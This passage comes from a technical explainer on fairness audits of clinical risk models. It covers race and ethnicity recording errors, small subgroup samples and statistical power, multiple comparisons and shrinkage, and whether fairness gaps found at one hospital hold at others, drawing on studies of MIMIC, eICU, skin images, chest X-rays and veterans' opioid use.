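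Recording can also change over time within one hospital. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the White share of intensive care admissions in Boston fell from 65.5% to 62.3% after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The share of unknown race rose in the same period, so part of the apparent decline may be due to missing entries. Listing "unknown" separately from "other" can prevent much of this confusion and adds only one row to a table.

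### Broad and detailed categories

Even correctly recorded labels can group people for whom a model works quite differently. Movva and colleagues tested this on 418,000 emergency visits in Boston. They divided four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) into 26 detailed ones and calculated four performance measures for models predicting three outcomes: hospital admission, death or intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within 72 hours.

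The researchers compared how much performance varied among the four broad groups with how much it varied among the detailed groups inside each one. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure. Small groups give noisier results, which could produce this pattern by itself, so the researchers repeated the comparison after shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones. The variation inside the broad groups was still larger in the same 9 combinations.

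For the models trained on Boston data, Brazilian patients had a significantly lower AUPRC than White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Part of this gap is expected, because AUPRC depends on prevalence and staff admitted Brazilian patients to hospital less often. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC and both error rates were correlated with outcome prevalence, while AUROC was not and showed fewer significant differences. Prevalence does not explain everything, because the detailed groups also differed in their illnesses and in how a given symptom related to risk.

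However, detailed labels are scarce. White patients chose only the broad category at 92% of their visits, and Black patients did so at 83% of theirs. These records therefore cannot be used to study most of the variation within those two groups.

### Conflicting entries

Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, examined emergency visits to 42 Michigan hospitals. Among patients with at least two visits to the same hospital or health system, the recorded race or ethnicity changed for 1.7% of adults and 7.0% of children. Calculated from the published counts, the share whose entry changed was about 0.8% for adults first recorded as White, 15% for those first recorded as "other" and 38% for those first recorded as multiracial.

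In English general practice records, 3.1% of 19.6 million patients had an ethnicity entry that conflicted with their latest one (*Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*). The figure was 1.1% for patients whose latest entry was White, 14.6% for Black, 22.4% for "Other" and 32.2% for Mixed.

Consistent entries can still be wrong. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* compared records with the answers of 117 patients at a US academic hospital and found that the recorded race differed from the patient's own answer in 13% of cases. The answer can also depend on who gives it. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, caregivers' descriptions differed from the teenagers' own in 18 of 96 cases, though often only by being more precise or more general.

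If mistakes in recorded race are unrelated to how well the model works, they make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose that a model predicts 80% of deaths among White patients and 60% among Black patients, and that 15% of the deaths labelled Black and 1% of those labelled White belong to the other group. The recorded sensitivities are then 63% for Black patients and 79.8% for White patients, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 17. This distortion is modest, but it could be large for a category such as "Mixed", where a third of entries conflict.

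### What 41 deaths can show

In Al Noman and colleagues' audit, sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients (33 of 41 deaths) and 74.7% for White patients (227 of 304 deaths). The 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with these counts, are 66% to 90% for Black patients and 69% to 79% for White patients. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small numbers.

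The gap of 5.8 points has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

√(0.805 × 0.195 / 41 + 0.747 × 0.253 / 304) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The gap's 95% interval runs from about 7 points in White patients' favour to 19 points in Black patients' favour, so it is unclear which group the model serves better. If the model had missed three more of the 41 deaths, the sign of the gap would have reversed.

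A study can work out in advance how many deaths it needs. To have an 80% chance (a power of 80%) of finding a significant difference between true sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

deaths per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To distinguish 0.80 from 0.70, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 deaths in each group. At 10% mortality, that means roughly 2,900 patients per group. Extra patients in the larger group help only up to a point. With seven times as many White deaths as Black deaths, as in this study, the Black group would still have to include about 150 to 180 deaths. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed.

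*KAISEN* (2026), a test of subgroup auditing on clinical risk models, found in simulations that even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Few audits have groups that large. The 78 subgroups in *KAISEN* have a median of 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, has 30.

The clearest ethnic difference in Al Noman and colleagues' results, which is too large to be chance, involves patients recorded as "Other". In the five "Other" subgroups with detailed figures, the model caught 109 of 112 deaths (97%, interval 92% to 99%). It raised false alarms for 28% of "Other" survivors, compared with 21% of White survivors. The death rate was 17% among "Other" patients and 10% among White patients. The study has only five ethnic categories, so "Other" presumably includes patients of unknown ethnicity, which makes its members the hardest to identify.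 Because the model has ethnicity as an input, it may have learned to associate this label with severe illness.

### How a demographic shift changes what a study can detect

The earlier example with 200 deaths showed that the demographic mix affects whether a study detects a constant gap. To see the effect in a realistic audit, take a cohort of 4,400 patients, as in Al Noman and colleagues' test set, with the same death rates and a sensitivity of about 75%. If Black patients replace White patients or the reverse, the study's ability to detect a gap changes as follows:

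| Black share of patients | Deaths among Black patients | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11 | 37 points | 20% |
| 11% | 41 | 20 points | 55% |
| 28% | 107 | 14 points | 84% |

Poor recording has the same effect as a smaller Black share, because each missing entry removes a Black patient from the Black group.

The number of deaths matters much more for sensitivity than the number of patients. Al Noman and colleagues' data included 113 Black women on Medicare and 106 in the "other" insurance category, but 18 of the first group died and only 5 of the second. A younger cohort can therefore include many patients from a group but too few deaths to estimate reliably how often a model misses them. A sample report in *An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV* (2022), which describes the software Al Noman and colleagues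 built on, lists a specificity of 1.0000 for American Indian patients but no sensitivity, because none of those in the test data died.

### The largest gap among many

Audits that examine many subgroups tend to highlight the largest gap. Each estimated gap is the true gap plus random error, and the largest of many estimates usually includes a large error that inflates it. It therefore overstates the true gap on average, and would probably shrink if researchers measured it again on new patients.

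Al Noman and colleagues' 30 combinations of ethnic group, sex and insurance had a median of five deaths, and sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%. If the model's true sensitivity were 75% in every combination and each had exactly five deaths, chance alone would produce a measured sensitivity of 100% in about seven combinations and 40% or less in about three. Even with 41 deaths in each, the highest of the 30 estimates would average about 14 percentage points above the true value.

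A gap picked from many comparisons can look more convincing than it is, as the two groups of Black women show. The model caught 17 of 18 deaths among those on Medicare (94%) and 2 of 5 among those in the "other" insurance category (40%). Taken alone, this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts). But it is one of 45 possible comparisons between the ten larger subgroups singled out in the study. Up to one pair with a p-value this low would be expected even if the model worked equally well for all ten.

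Most of the extreme results come from small groups. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) compared ten hospitals, one of which had fairness gaps quite unlike the others. That hospital had only 74 minority patients, of whom three to seven would have died at death rates typical of these hospitals. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), the largest estimate was for a subgroup with a great deal of uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, standard formulas for that uncertainty were unreliable until subgroups had about 200 patients.

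### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to report an interval and the number of deaths for every subgroup. Readers can then see that a gap is uncertain, but not whether it exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a gap that isn't statistically significant as unresolved. In its experiments, a planted 15-point gap was detectable in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. For groups too small to test, it suggests using other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how the group's label could affect the decision.

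Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit from a group's size and the overall rate of a given prediction. The same reasoning applies to missed deaths. If a model misses 25% of deaths overall, it would miss both deaths in a subgroup with only two about 6% of the time by chance, so even missing both would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

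Analysts can guard against chance findings among many comparisons with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The clinical audit in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this. The correction lowers power, so with 30 comparisons the number of deaths needed per group rises from 290 to about 590. Analysts can also find the worst subgroup in one half of the data and measure its gap in the other half. This removes the upward bias that comes from picking the worst subgroup, but it halves the number of deaths available for each step.

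A third approach compares the observed gaps with those that arise when group membership is random. In its simplest form, an analyst shuffles the ethnicity and sex labels among patients, recalculates the largest gap, and repeats this many times. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, chance is enough to explain it. Fairlogue, a software toolkit, includes a related comparison in its audits. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) applies Fairlogue to two models built on All of Us records. One predicts bleeding in people taking certain antidepressants, and the other is a version of the stroke model described earlier.

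In the stroke model, the gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points between races and 3.2 points between men and women, but 9.4 points across the four combinations of race and sex. The larger gap may reflect chance rather than unfairness to one combination. The test set had 353 strokes, and if they were spread in proportion to the size of each group, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 10 points. The Fairlogue comparison led to the same conclusion, and most of the gaps in the bleeding models were also no larger than randomly assigned group membership would produce.

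That does not show that the models are fair. The bleeding study had 183 Asian participants, about ten of whom would have had a bleeding event at the average rate, so a random-label comparison could miss even a large gap for them. Souligne and Subbian also treat overlapping confidence intervals as a sign that groups do not differ, which is too lenient a test. The intervals for the two groups of Black women overlap slightly (12% to 77% and 74% to 99%), but a direct comparison gives p = 0.02. A gap that clearly exceeds those produced by shuffling labels may still come from differences in age or illness, because simple shuffling also breaks the link between group and those factors.

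Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, moves each subgroup's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves it furthest when the subgroup has few deaths. The weight on the subgroup's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the subgroup's number of deaths, p is the overall sensitivity, and τ is how much the true sensitivities typically vary between subgroups. With p = 75% and τ = 5 points, three of Al Noman and colleagues' subgroups change as follows:

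| Subgroup | Deaths | Own sensitivity | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, "other" insurance | 5 | 40% | 6% | 73% |
| Black women, Medicare | 18 | 94% | 19% | 79% |
| White men, Medicare | 101 | 78% | 57% | 77% |

On average, the pooled estimates are closer to the truth than the raw ones, and the largest gap is less exaggerated. But if the model does miss most deaths among Black women in the first subgroup, pooling hides the problem because there are so few of them. The result also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from small groups. With τ = 15 points, the first estimate would be 62% instead of 73%.

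Researchers usually handle small groups by leaving them out or merging them. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which uses MIMIC, omits Native American patients because there are too few and the "Other" category because it is too vague. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara merge Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one "minority" group, and acknowledge that this conceals which groups the models favour.

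Merging ethnic groups can also distort comparisons between cohorts with different ethnic mixes. Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of deaths among Black patients, 80% among Asian patients and 75% among White patients at every hospital. In Röösli and colleagues' Boston cohort, Black patients outnumber Asian patients by about four to one, so the model would predict 65% of deaths in a merged Black and Asian group. In their Stanford cohort, Asian patients outnumber Black patients by more than two to one, so it would predict 75%. The gap between the merged group and White patients would be 10 points in Boston and zero at Stanford, even though the model's sensitivity for each ethnic group is the same at both.

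## Whether fairness results hold in another hospital

In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), a model built on MIMIC-IV passed its developers' fairness check. They allowed gaps between subgroups of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in false negative rate, and the largest gaps among 62,285 Boston records were 0.030 and 3.4 percentage points. They did not test the model at another hospital. Since 2022, other teams have applied finished models to new patients and measured the gaps again.

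If two hospitals differed only in the proportions of their subgroups, a fixed model with a fixed threshold would have the same gaps between subgroups at both, apart from chance. So if a gap changes, the patients or their records differed in some other way, the analysts moved the threshold, or a small subgroup gave a noisy estimate.

### A Boston mortality model at Stanford

In 2022, Röösli and colleagues tested the benchmark mortality model on unseen Boston stays, then on all 6,407 stays in a Stanford cohort built with the same rules. Finally, they retrained it on Stanford patients and tested the new version on held-out Stanford stays. The Boston stays date from 2001 to 2012 and the Stanford stays from 2014 to 2019.

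| | Share of stays, Boston | Share of stays, Stanford | Died, Boston | Died, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.2% | 52.5% | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| Black | 9.5% | 5.5% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.2% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| Asian | 2.3% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| Other | 13.8% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 13.2% | 10.2% |

Stanford's patients were also younger (37% were 70 or over, against 43% in Boston), and twice as many were on Medicaid (16% against 9%).

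The difference in patient mix explains little of Stanford's lower death rate, so the shift between the two hospitals is not purely demographic. If patients in each ethnic group had died at that group's Boston rate, Stanford's death rate would have been 12.8%. The same calculation by age band gives 12.7%. The actual rate was 10.2%, because death rates within the groups differed between the hospitals. At Stanford they were a third lower among White patients and higher among Hispanic patients.

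The measurements differed too. On average, Boston's records have blood pressure for about 43 of the first 48 hours, and Stanford's have it for about 20. Height was missing for 81% of Boston stays and 10% of Stanford stays. Capillary refill rate, one of the model's 17 inputs, was not available at Stanford.

The Boston model's AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.827 at Stanford, and the share of deaths it caught fell from 25.5% to 18.6%. Retraining raised the AUROC to 0.872. The table shows the gaps by race and insurance at each stage, with approximate numbers of deaths. These numbers are calculated from the published rates, assuming that the Boston test set was about 15% of the cohort, like the one used after retraining. The margins of error are for a subgroup AUROC of 0.80.

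| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Retrained model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients compared with White | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Deaths among Black patients | 29 | 33 | 4 |
| Margin of error | ±0.10 | ±0.09 | ±0.27 |
| Medicaid patients compared with private | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |
| Deaths among Medicaid patients | 23 | 104 | 15 |
| Margin of error | ±0.11 | ±0.05 | ±0.14 |

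The insurance gap appeared in the two tests with few Medicaid deaths but not in the one with many. The Boston model may really have performed worse for Medicaid patients in Boston than at Stanford. Or the Boston gap may have been largely chance, in which case the larger test gave the better estimate. These results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

For Black patients, two tests with about 30 deaths each found a gap in the same direction, which is moderate evidence that the gap is real. Röösli and colleagues describe the gap as even stronger after retraining, but that result depends on about four deaths. They calculated their intervals by resampling the same test patients 10,000 times, which cannot show how differently the model might have scored four other patients who died.

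#### The argument from event rates

Röösli and colleagues reasoned that the rarity of an outcome affects how well a model appears to perform. They therefore attributed a performance gap between two groups to unfairness only if the groups had similar death rates, or if the difference in death rates should have favored the group that did worse. In the Boston test set, 11.3% of White patients and 9.7% of Black patients died. According to Röösli and colleagues, the higher rate should have put White patients at a disadvantage. The model nevertheless had a better AUROC and AUPRC for White patients, so they concluded that it was unfair to Black patients.

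AUPRC tends to rise with the death rate. Suppose a threshold catches 40% of deaths and flags 3% of survivors in both groups. The positive predictive value is then 63% at a death rate of 11.3% and 59% at 9.7%. We would therefore expect White patients to have some of their advantage on AUPRC even if the model worked equally well for both groups.

AUROC does not depend directly on the death rate but on how widely risk varies within a group, so similar death rates in two groups do not show that an AUROC gap between them is unfair. The results at both hospitals show an AUROC gap between Black and White patients, but the death rates are not enough to identify its cause.

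In the Stanford records, Medicare patients scored about one point higher on the Charlson index of chronic illness than other patients at the same percentile of predicted risk. This could mean that the model underestimates their risk, and it did predict too few deaths among them at Stanford. But Medicare patients are mostly over 65, and the model's inputs do not include chronic illness, so the difference is probably due to the limited inputs as much as to bias.

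A later external test at the same Boston hospital found a different result for race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* applied SOFA-2, a bedside score of organ failure, to MIMIC-IV. The AUROC was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.77 for White patients, and no difference between White patients and another recorded group was statistically significant. The clearest problem was among the 14.3% of patients with no recorded race, who died at nearly twice the average rate. Their odds of death were about 1.9 times what the score predicted. The gap that Röösli and colleagues found may therefore be specific to one model and its inputs, rather than common to mortality prediction in Boston.

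### Ten hospitals and a hundred pairs

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) compared many pairs of hospitals in the eICU database. Their data covered 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, but the main fairness results come from the ten largest. They trained a logistic regression on 1,631 stays from one hospital, using 14 variables from the first 24 hours, and tested it on 1,631 stays from another. They repeated this for every pair, with 100 random samples for each. The model did not use race as an input. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, merged into one "minority" group, with everyone else.

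The median AUROC at the test hospital was 0.80. The median absolute gap in false negative rates between minority and majority patients was 9.2 percentage points (interquartile range 4.6 to 16.8). The model missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients in some hospital pairs and among majority patients in others. A model's AUROC and calibration at a new hospital did not indicate how large its fairness gap would be, so the paper recommends checking fairness separately.

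Chance alone would produce gaps between the groups even if the models treated them identically. Suppose that 6.5% of 1,631 patients die (106 deaths), that a tenth of the deaths are among minority patients, and that the model misses 28% of deaths in each group. The median gap in miss rates would then be about 10 percentage points, and the middle half of gaps would run from about 5 to 16. If a fifth of the deaths were among minority patients, the median would be about 7 points and the middle half would run from about 4 to 13. The observed gaps are close to these ranges. The study is therefore strong evidence that the results of a fairness audit with this many patients will differ between hospitals, but much weaker evidence that the models' underlying fairness differs.

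The researchers also pooled the hospitals into four US regions, trained and tested on 5,000 stays from each, and concluded that pooling did not alleviate the disparities. But the median gap fell from 9.2 to 4.0 points, at least as large a drop as tripling the sample would produce if the gaps were mostly chance. For a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points against minority patients, with an interval from −7.7 to 17.4. The paper nevertheless reports that this gap is above zero with p = 10⁻⁵. That test treats the 100 random samples as independent evidence, although they all come from the same hospitals' patients, so drawing 1,000 samples would have made the p-value smaller without adding any patients.

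Singh and colleagues also set the threshold at the test hospital's death rate, so the same model flagged patients at different scores in different hospitals. The study cannot separate the effect of the changing threshold from the effect of a change in patients.

### Tests that locate a shift

To find out why results changed, Singh and colleagues first measured how much the hospitals' data differed, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares patients' similarity to others at their own hospital with their similarity to patients at the other hospital, and it is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly. But the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration, so a hospital could not use it to predict how well an imported model would work.

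They then ran an algorithm that infers a causal diagram from patterns of independence in the data. In the diagram, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory results. Changes in the remaining vital signs and results followed from these. Race directly affected nine variables, and four of those also varied by hospital. The link between race and the model's inputs therefore differed between hospitals, which is a reason to expect fairness gaps to change.

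Schrouff and colleagues, also in 2022, start from a causal diagram drawn by hand and test each possible arrow from S, the variable that marks the cohort. The test has four steps:

1. Take a variable, such as the diagnosis, and list its direct causes in the diagram, such as age and sex.
2. Train a classifier to tell from those causes alone which cohort a patient came from, and use it to weight the patients so that the causes have the same distribution in both cohorts.
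3. Compare the weighted average of the variable between the cohorts.
4. Repeat on many random resamples. If the averages differ by more than chance allows, draw an arrow from S to the variable.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at both hospitals. Older patients make up 25% of patients at the first hospital and 75% at the second, so the raw prevalences are 15% and 25%. Weighted to equal numbers of younger and older patients, both become 20%, so the difference in prevalence comes from age and there is no arrow from S to the diagnosis. If the disease instead affected 40% of older patients at the second hospital, the weighted prevalences would be 20% and 25%. With enough patients, the test would detect this difference, and the diagram would include the arrow.

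An image has too many values to test directly, so the researchers reduced each one to the output of a model trained to predict the diagnosis. They checked the method on data where they knew what had changed. When they compared one dataset with itself, the tests raised false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of cases, around the intended 5%. When they removed some younger acne patients, the tests correctly found changes in age and acne, and no change in the images.

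A negative result is less informative. The test compares averages, so it misses a change in spread that doesn't affect the average. It also loses power when the cohorts are easy to tell apart, because a few patients then carry very large weights. In the intensive care data below, the classifier identified the cohort correctly 87% of the time, and according to the paper, the tests on those data may have been too weak.

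*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also measures how much of a change in performance each shift explains. It replaces one part of the first site's data distribution at a time with the second site's and records how much performance changes at each step. It then divides each change among the individual variables using Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could be added. The method explains a drop in overall performance, but running it separately for each subgroup would show whether the same variables account for the drop in each.

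### Skin images from the United States to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues applied their tests to two models. One classified photographs of skin problems into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US remote dermatology service and tested it on 1,924 further US cases and 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

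| Age | US, correct | Colombia, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |

The model looked fair by age in the US data but did much worse for older patients in Colombia. That 12.86-point gap is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points with 226 patients in the oldest group. The gap between women and men stayed close to one point, but the model went from doing slightly better for women to doing slightly better for men.

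The Colombian patients' older age (a median of 44 against 40) cannot explain the result. A change in age mix alone would not change accuracy within each age band, and because the US rows of the table are almost identical, overall accuracy would have stayed near 88% for any mix of adults. Instead, accuracy fell in every age band, and most in the oldest.

The tests found that all three parts of the data had changed. Age differed, but sex did not. After adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnoses differed in frequency. The images also differed. Among older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. Diagnoses that are more common in older patients and harder to recognise could widen an age gap. But the relationship between age and accuracy also changed within single diagnoses. Accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis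 rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, so a different mix of diagnoses cannot be the whole explanation.

The same model's age gap was even larger at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where it was correct 87.5% of the time for patients under 30 and 66.2% for those aged 65 or over. After adjustment, 25 of the 27 diagnoses differed in frequency, and cancers were more common at these clinics. Biopsies had confirmed some of the Australian labels, while clinicians had labelled the US cases from the images, so annotation shift may also have contributed.

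The researchers then trained a model on the US and Australian cases together and tested it in Colombia. Overall accuracy held up better than before, but the age gap for the model's first choice barely changed, at 11.4 points compared with 11.5 without the Australian data. More varied training data do not necessarily make fairness transfer, here because neither source resembled Colombia in the ways that mattered for older patients.

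### From general to cardiac intensive care

The other model used the first 24 hours of a patient's MIMIC-III data to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 17,641 patients from the Boston hospital's medical, surgical and trauma units, then applied it to 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units. The hospital, record system and period were the same, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of demographic mix, because cardiac patients are admitted for different reasons than patients in the other units.

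| Age | General units, accuracy | Cardiac units, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Largest gap | 7.4 points | 7.0 points |

The largest gap between age groups was almost the same in the general and cardiac units. But patients aged 45 to 64 were 5 points behind the best group in the general units and 1 point behind in the cardiac units. An audit that reported only the largest age gap for each unit would have missed this difference. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7 points.

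Men made up 65% of the cardiac patients and 50% of the others, and the cardiac patients were older. After adjustment for age and sex, five of 30 chronic illnesses differed in frequency, and treatments differed too. The tests found no direct effect on vital signs and laboratory results (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18), but these two tests had little power. The reason for admission probably explains most of the differences, and the model did not have it as an input.

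#### Why a correction at home made things worse elsewhere

The researchers then corrected the age gap in the general units by adjusting the finished model's predictions for each age group until the groups had equal error rates there. In those units, the equalized odds gap fell to almost zero and the accuracy gap fell from about 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, after the same adjustment, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap rose from 7 points to 11.4.

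The adjustment fits the errors in the units where the developers made it, and it can widen the gap in other units. Suppose a model catches 70% of long stays among older patients and 80% among younger ones in the general units. Lowering the threshold for older patients raises their figure to 80% and closes the gap. Suppose the original model caught 82% among older patients and 80% among younger ones in the cardiac units. If the lower threshold adds the same 10 points there, the figure for older patients rises to 92%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 12.

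If a correction removes a gap of size c at the home site and shifts the gap at a new site by the same amount, a gap of g there becomes g − c. The correction narrows the new site's gap only if that gap has the same direction as the one at home and is more than half its size. If the sites differ only in subgroup proportions, g equals c and the corrected gap is zero at both. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) proves this case for equalized odds. In Boston, the age groups ranked in a different order in the two kinds of unit, so a correction for one did not suit the other.

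The real correction probably changed the gap by different amounts in the two places. If the change had been the same, the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units could have been at most about 0.10, the sum of the two original gaps. The measured gap was 0.16, but it varied by ±0.04 between training runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. A larger change in the cardiac units would make sense if many patients there had scores close to the thresholds that the correction moved.

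Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting some data from the intended hospital early enough to run these tests before choosing a correction. They also mention adapting the model to each site afterwards, which means maintaining a separate version for every hospital.

### X-ray models at home and elsewhere

One model's failure to transfer could be chance, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 3,456 models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained the models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, with one model for each combination of four labels, four patient characteristics, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The labels were "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the characteristics were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. Four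 of the six methods were meant to reduce gaps between groups or hide the patient's group. The team tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Of these five, only CheXpert, from Stanford, records race, so the results for race compare Boston with Stanford.

Across the 16 combinations of label and characteristic, the correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for pleural effusion and age, to −0.50, for pneumothorax and sex combined with race. It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more. For overall AUROC, the correlation was high in every combination. A developer can therefore expect the most accurate model in Boston to be among the most accurate elsewhere, but can't assume that the fairest model there will be among the fairest elsewhere.

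A negative correlation means that models that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair at the new one. This can happen when methods that close a gap at the original hospital do so by shifting one group's scores. If that group had no gap at the new hospital, the shift creates one, and the models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital will have the largest gaps at the new one. A high correlation does not mean that gaps stay the same size, because every model's gap could double at the new hospital without changing the models' order.

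The negative result for pneumothorax is also based on a small number of images. It compared Black women with White men, and Black women supplied 2.6% of CheXpert's images. At the overall pneumothorax rate of 8.7%, a test set of 15% of the images would contain about 75 images of Black women with the condition, some of them probably from the same patient.

#### Splitting the change between two groups

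To describe how a gap changes, Yang, Zhang and colleagues split it into three parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

One example is a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert and applied to MIMIC-CXR. The measure is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy.

| | Change from Stanford to Boston |
|---|---|
| Women | +3.9 points |
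| Men | +0.8 points |
| Gap between women and men | From −0.1 to 3.2 points |

The parts add up to 3.0 points instead of 3.2, probably because of rounding. The model got worse for both sexes but much worse for women, so although it had looked fair at Stanford, it underdiagnosed women in Boston. In the paper's wider set of examples, such uneven effects made up a large part of the gaps at new sites, and the paper concludes that limiting them matters at least as much as closing gaps at the original hospital.

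The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model and any two cohorts. It shows which group's results changed, which helps in deciding whose records to examine, but not why they changed. The women in Boston may have been younger or had different illnesses, the model may have been less suited to the Boston scanners, or the change may have come from the threshold. A natural next step for the 3.9 points would be to apply the method of Cai and colleagues, which separates a change in the mix of patients from a change in errors among similar patients.

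The threshold is a serious possible explanation, since a different threshold could by itself change the gap. For each dataset, Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, and that threshold depends heavily on prevalence. "No finding" applies to 39.8% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 10.0% in CheXpert, so the two thresholds were probably quite different.

The researchers also tested prevalence and images for shifts between sites, both overall and within subgroups, and found differences in every case. With hundreds of thousands of images, even differences too small to matter would be statistically significant. They also balanced the Boston test set for age, race and prevalence. Some gaps narrowed, such as the race gap for "no finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly, but others remained. Similarly, in the balanced test sets of Glocker and colleagues, the gap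 between Black and White patients almost vanished for "no finding" but not for effusion.

#### Choosing a model when the new site is unknown

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then compared ways to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. For 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient characteristic, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap exceeded that of the best possible choice. Choosing the model whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' age, sex or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, one that hides the patient's group from the model gave the smallest gaps on outside data.

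This does not contradict the proof by Jones and colleagues that hiding the group cannot both work and be harmless, because their proof covers only training and test patients from the same distribution, and here the hospitals differed. If the link between age and disease in Boston does not hold in Spain, a model that relies on it will make uneven errors there, while a model that ignores it may not. At the training hospital, models for "no finding" with smaller gaps in error rates between subgroups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age, as expected from the conflict between the two criteria.

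The p-value of 10⁻⁹³ overstates the support for this selection rule. As with the regional results from eICU, the figure appears to come from 1,000 resamples of the same 42 combinations, many of which share a dataset. The rule is reasonable to try when nothing is known about the new hospital, but measuring the gaps directly is more informative if a few hundred labelled local cases are available.

### Opioid use among veterans

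Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, applied Röösli and colleagues' three stages to a much larger outside cohort. Their model predicts prolonged opioid use, defined as at least one new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. They developed it on a Stanford cohort of 41,929 patients, 14.7% of whom had the outcome, and tested it on 397,150 patients from the US Veterans Health Administration, 34.3% of whom had it.

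The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. At Stanford, the authors found equal performance across subgroups, and among veterans they found significant differences:

| Subgroup | AUROC among veterans |
|---|---|
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Depression / no depression | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Severe / mild chronic illness | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Opioids in the year before surgery / none | 0.63 / 0.68 |

Most of these gaps are so small that they could have existed at Stanford without the test there detecting them. The test had 8,301 patients, and for a subgroup of 1,000 with the average outcome rate, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.74 is about ±0.05, much larger than a gap of 0.01 or 0.02. Apart from the gap for earlier opioid use, which is a clinical rather than a demographic characteristic, the study gives little reason to think the model became less fair outside Stanford.

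The overall AUROC of 0.70 is higher than the AUROC for either opioid group because it also counts pairs with one patient from each group, and patients who had taken opioids before surgery were much more likely to continue. The overall AUROC therefore depends partly on the share of veterans who had taken opioids before surgery.

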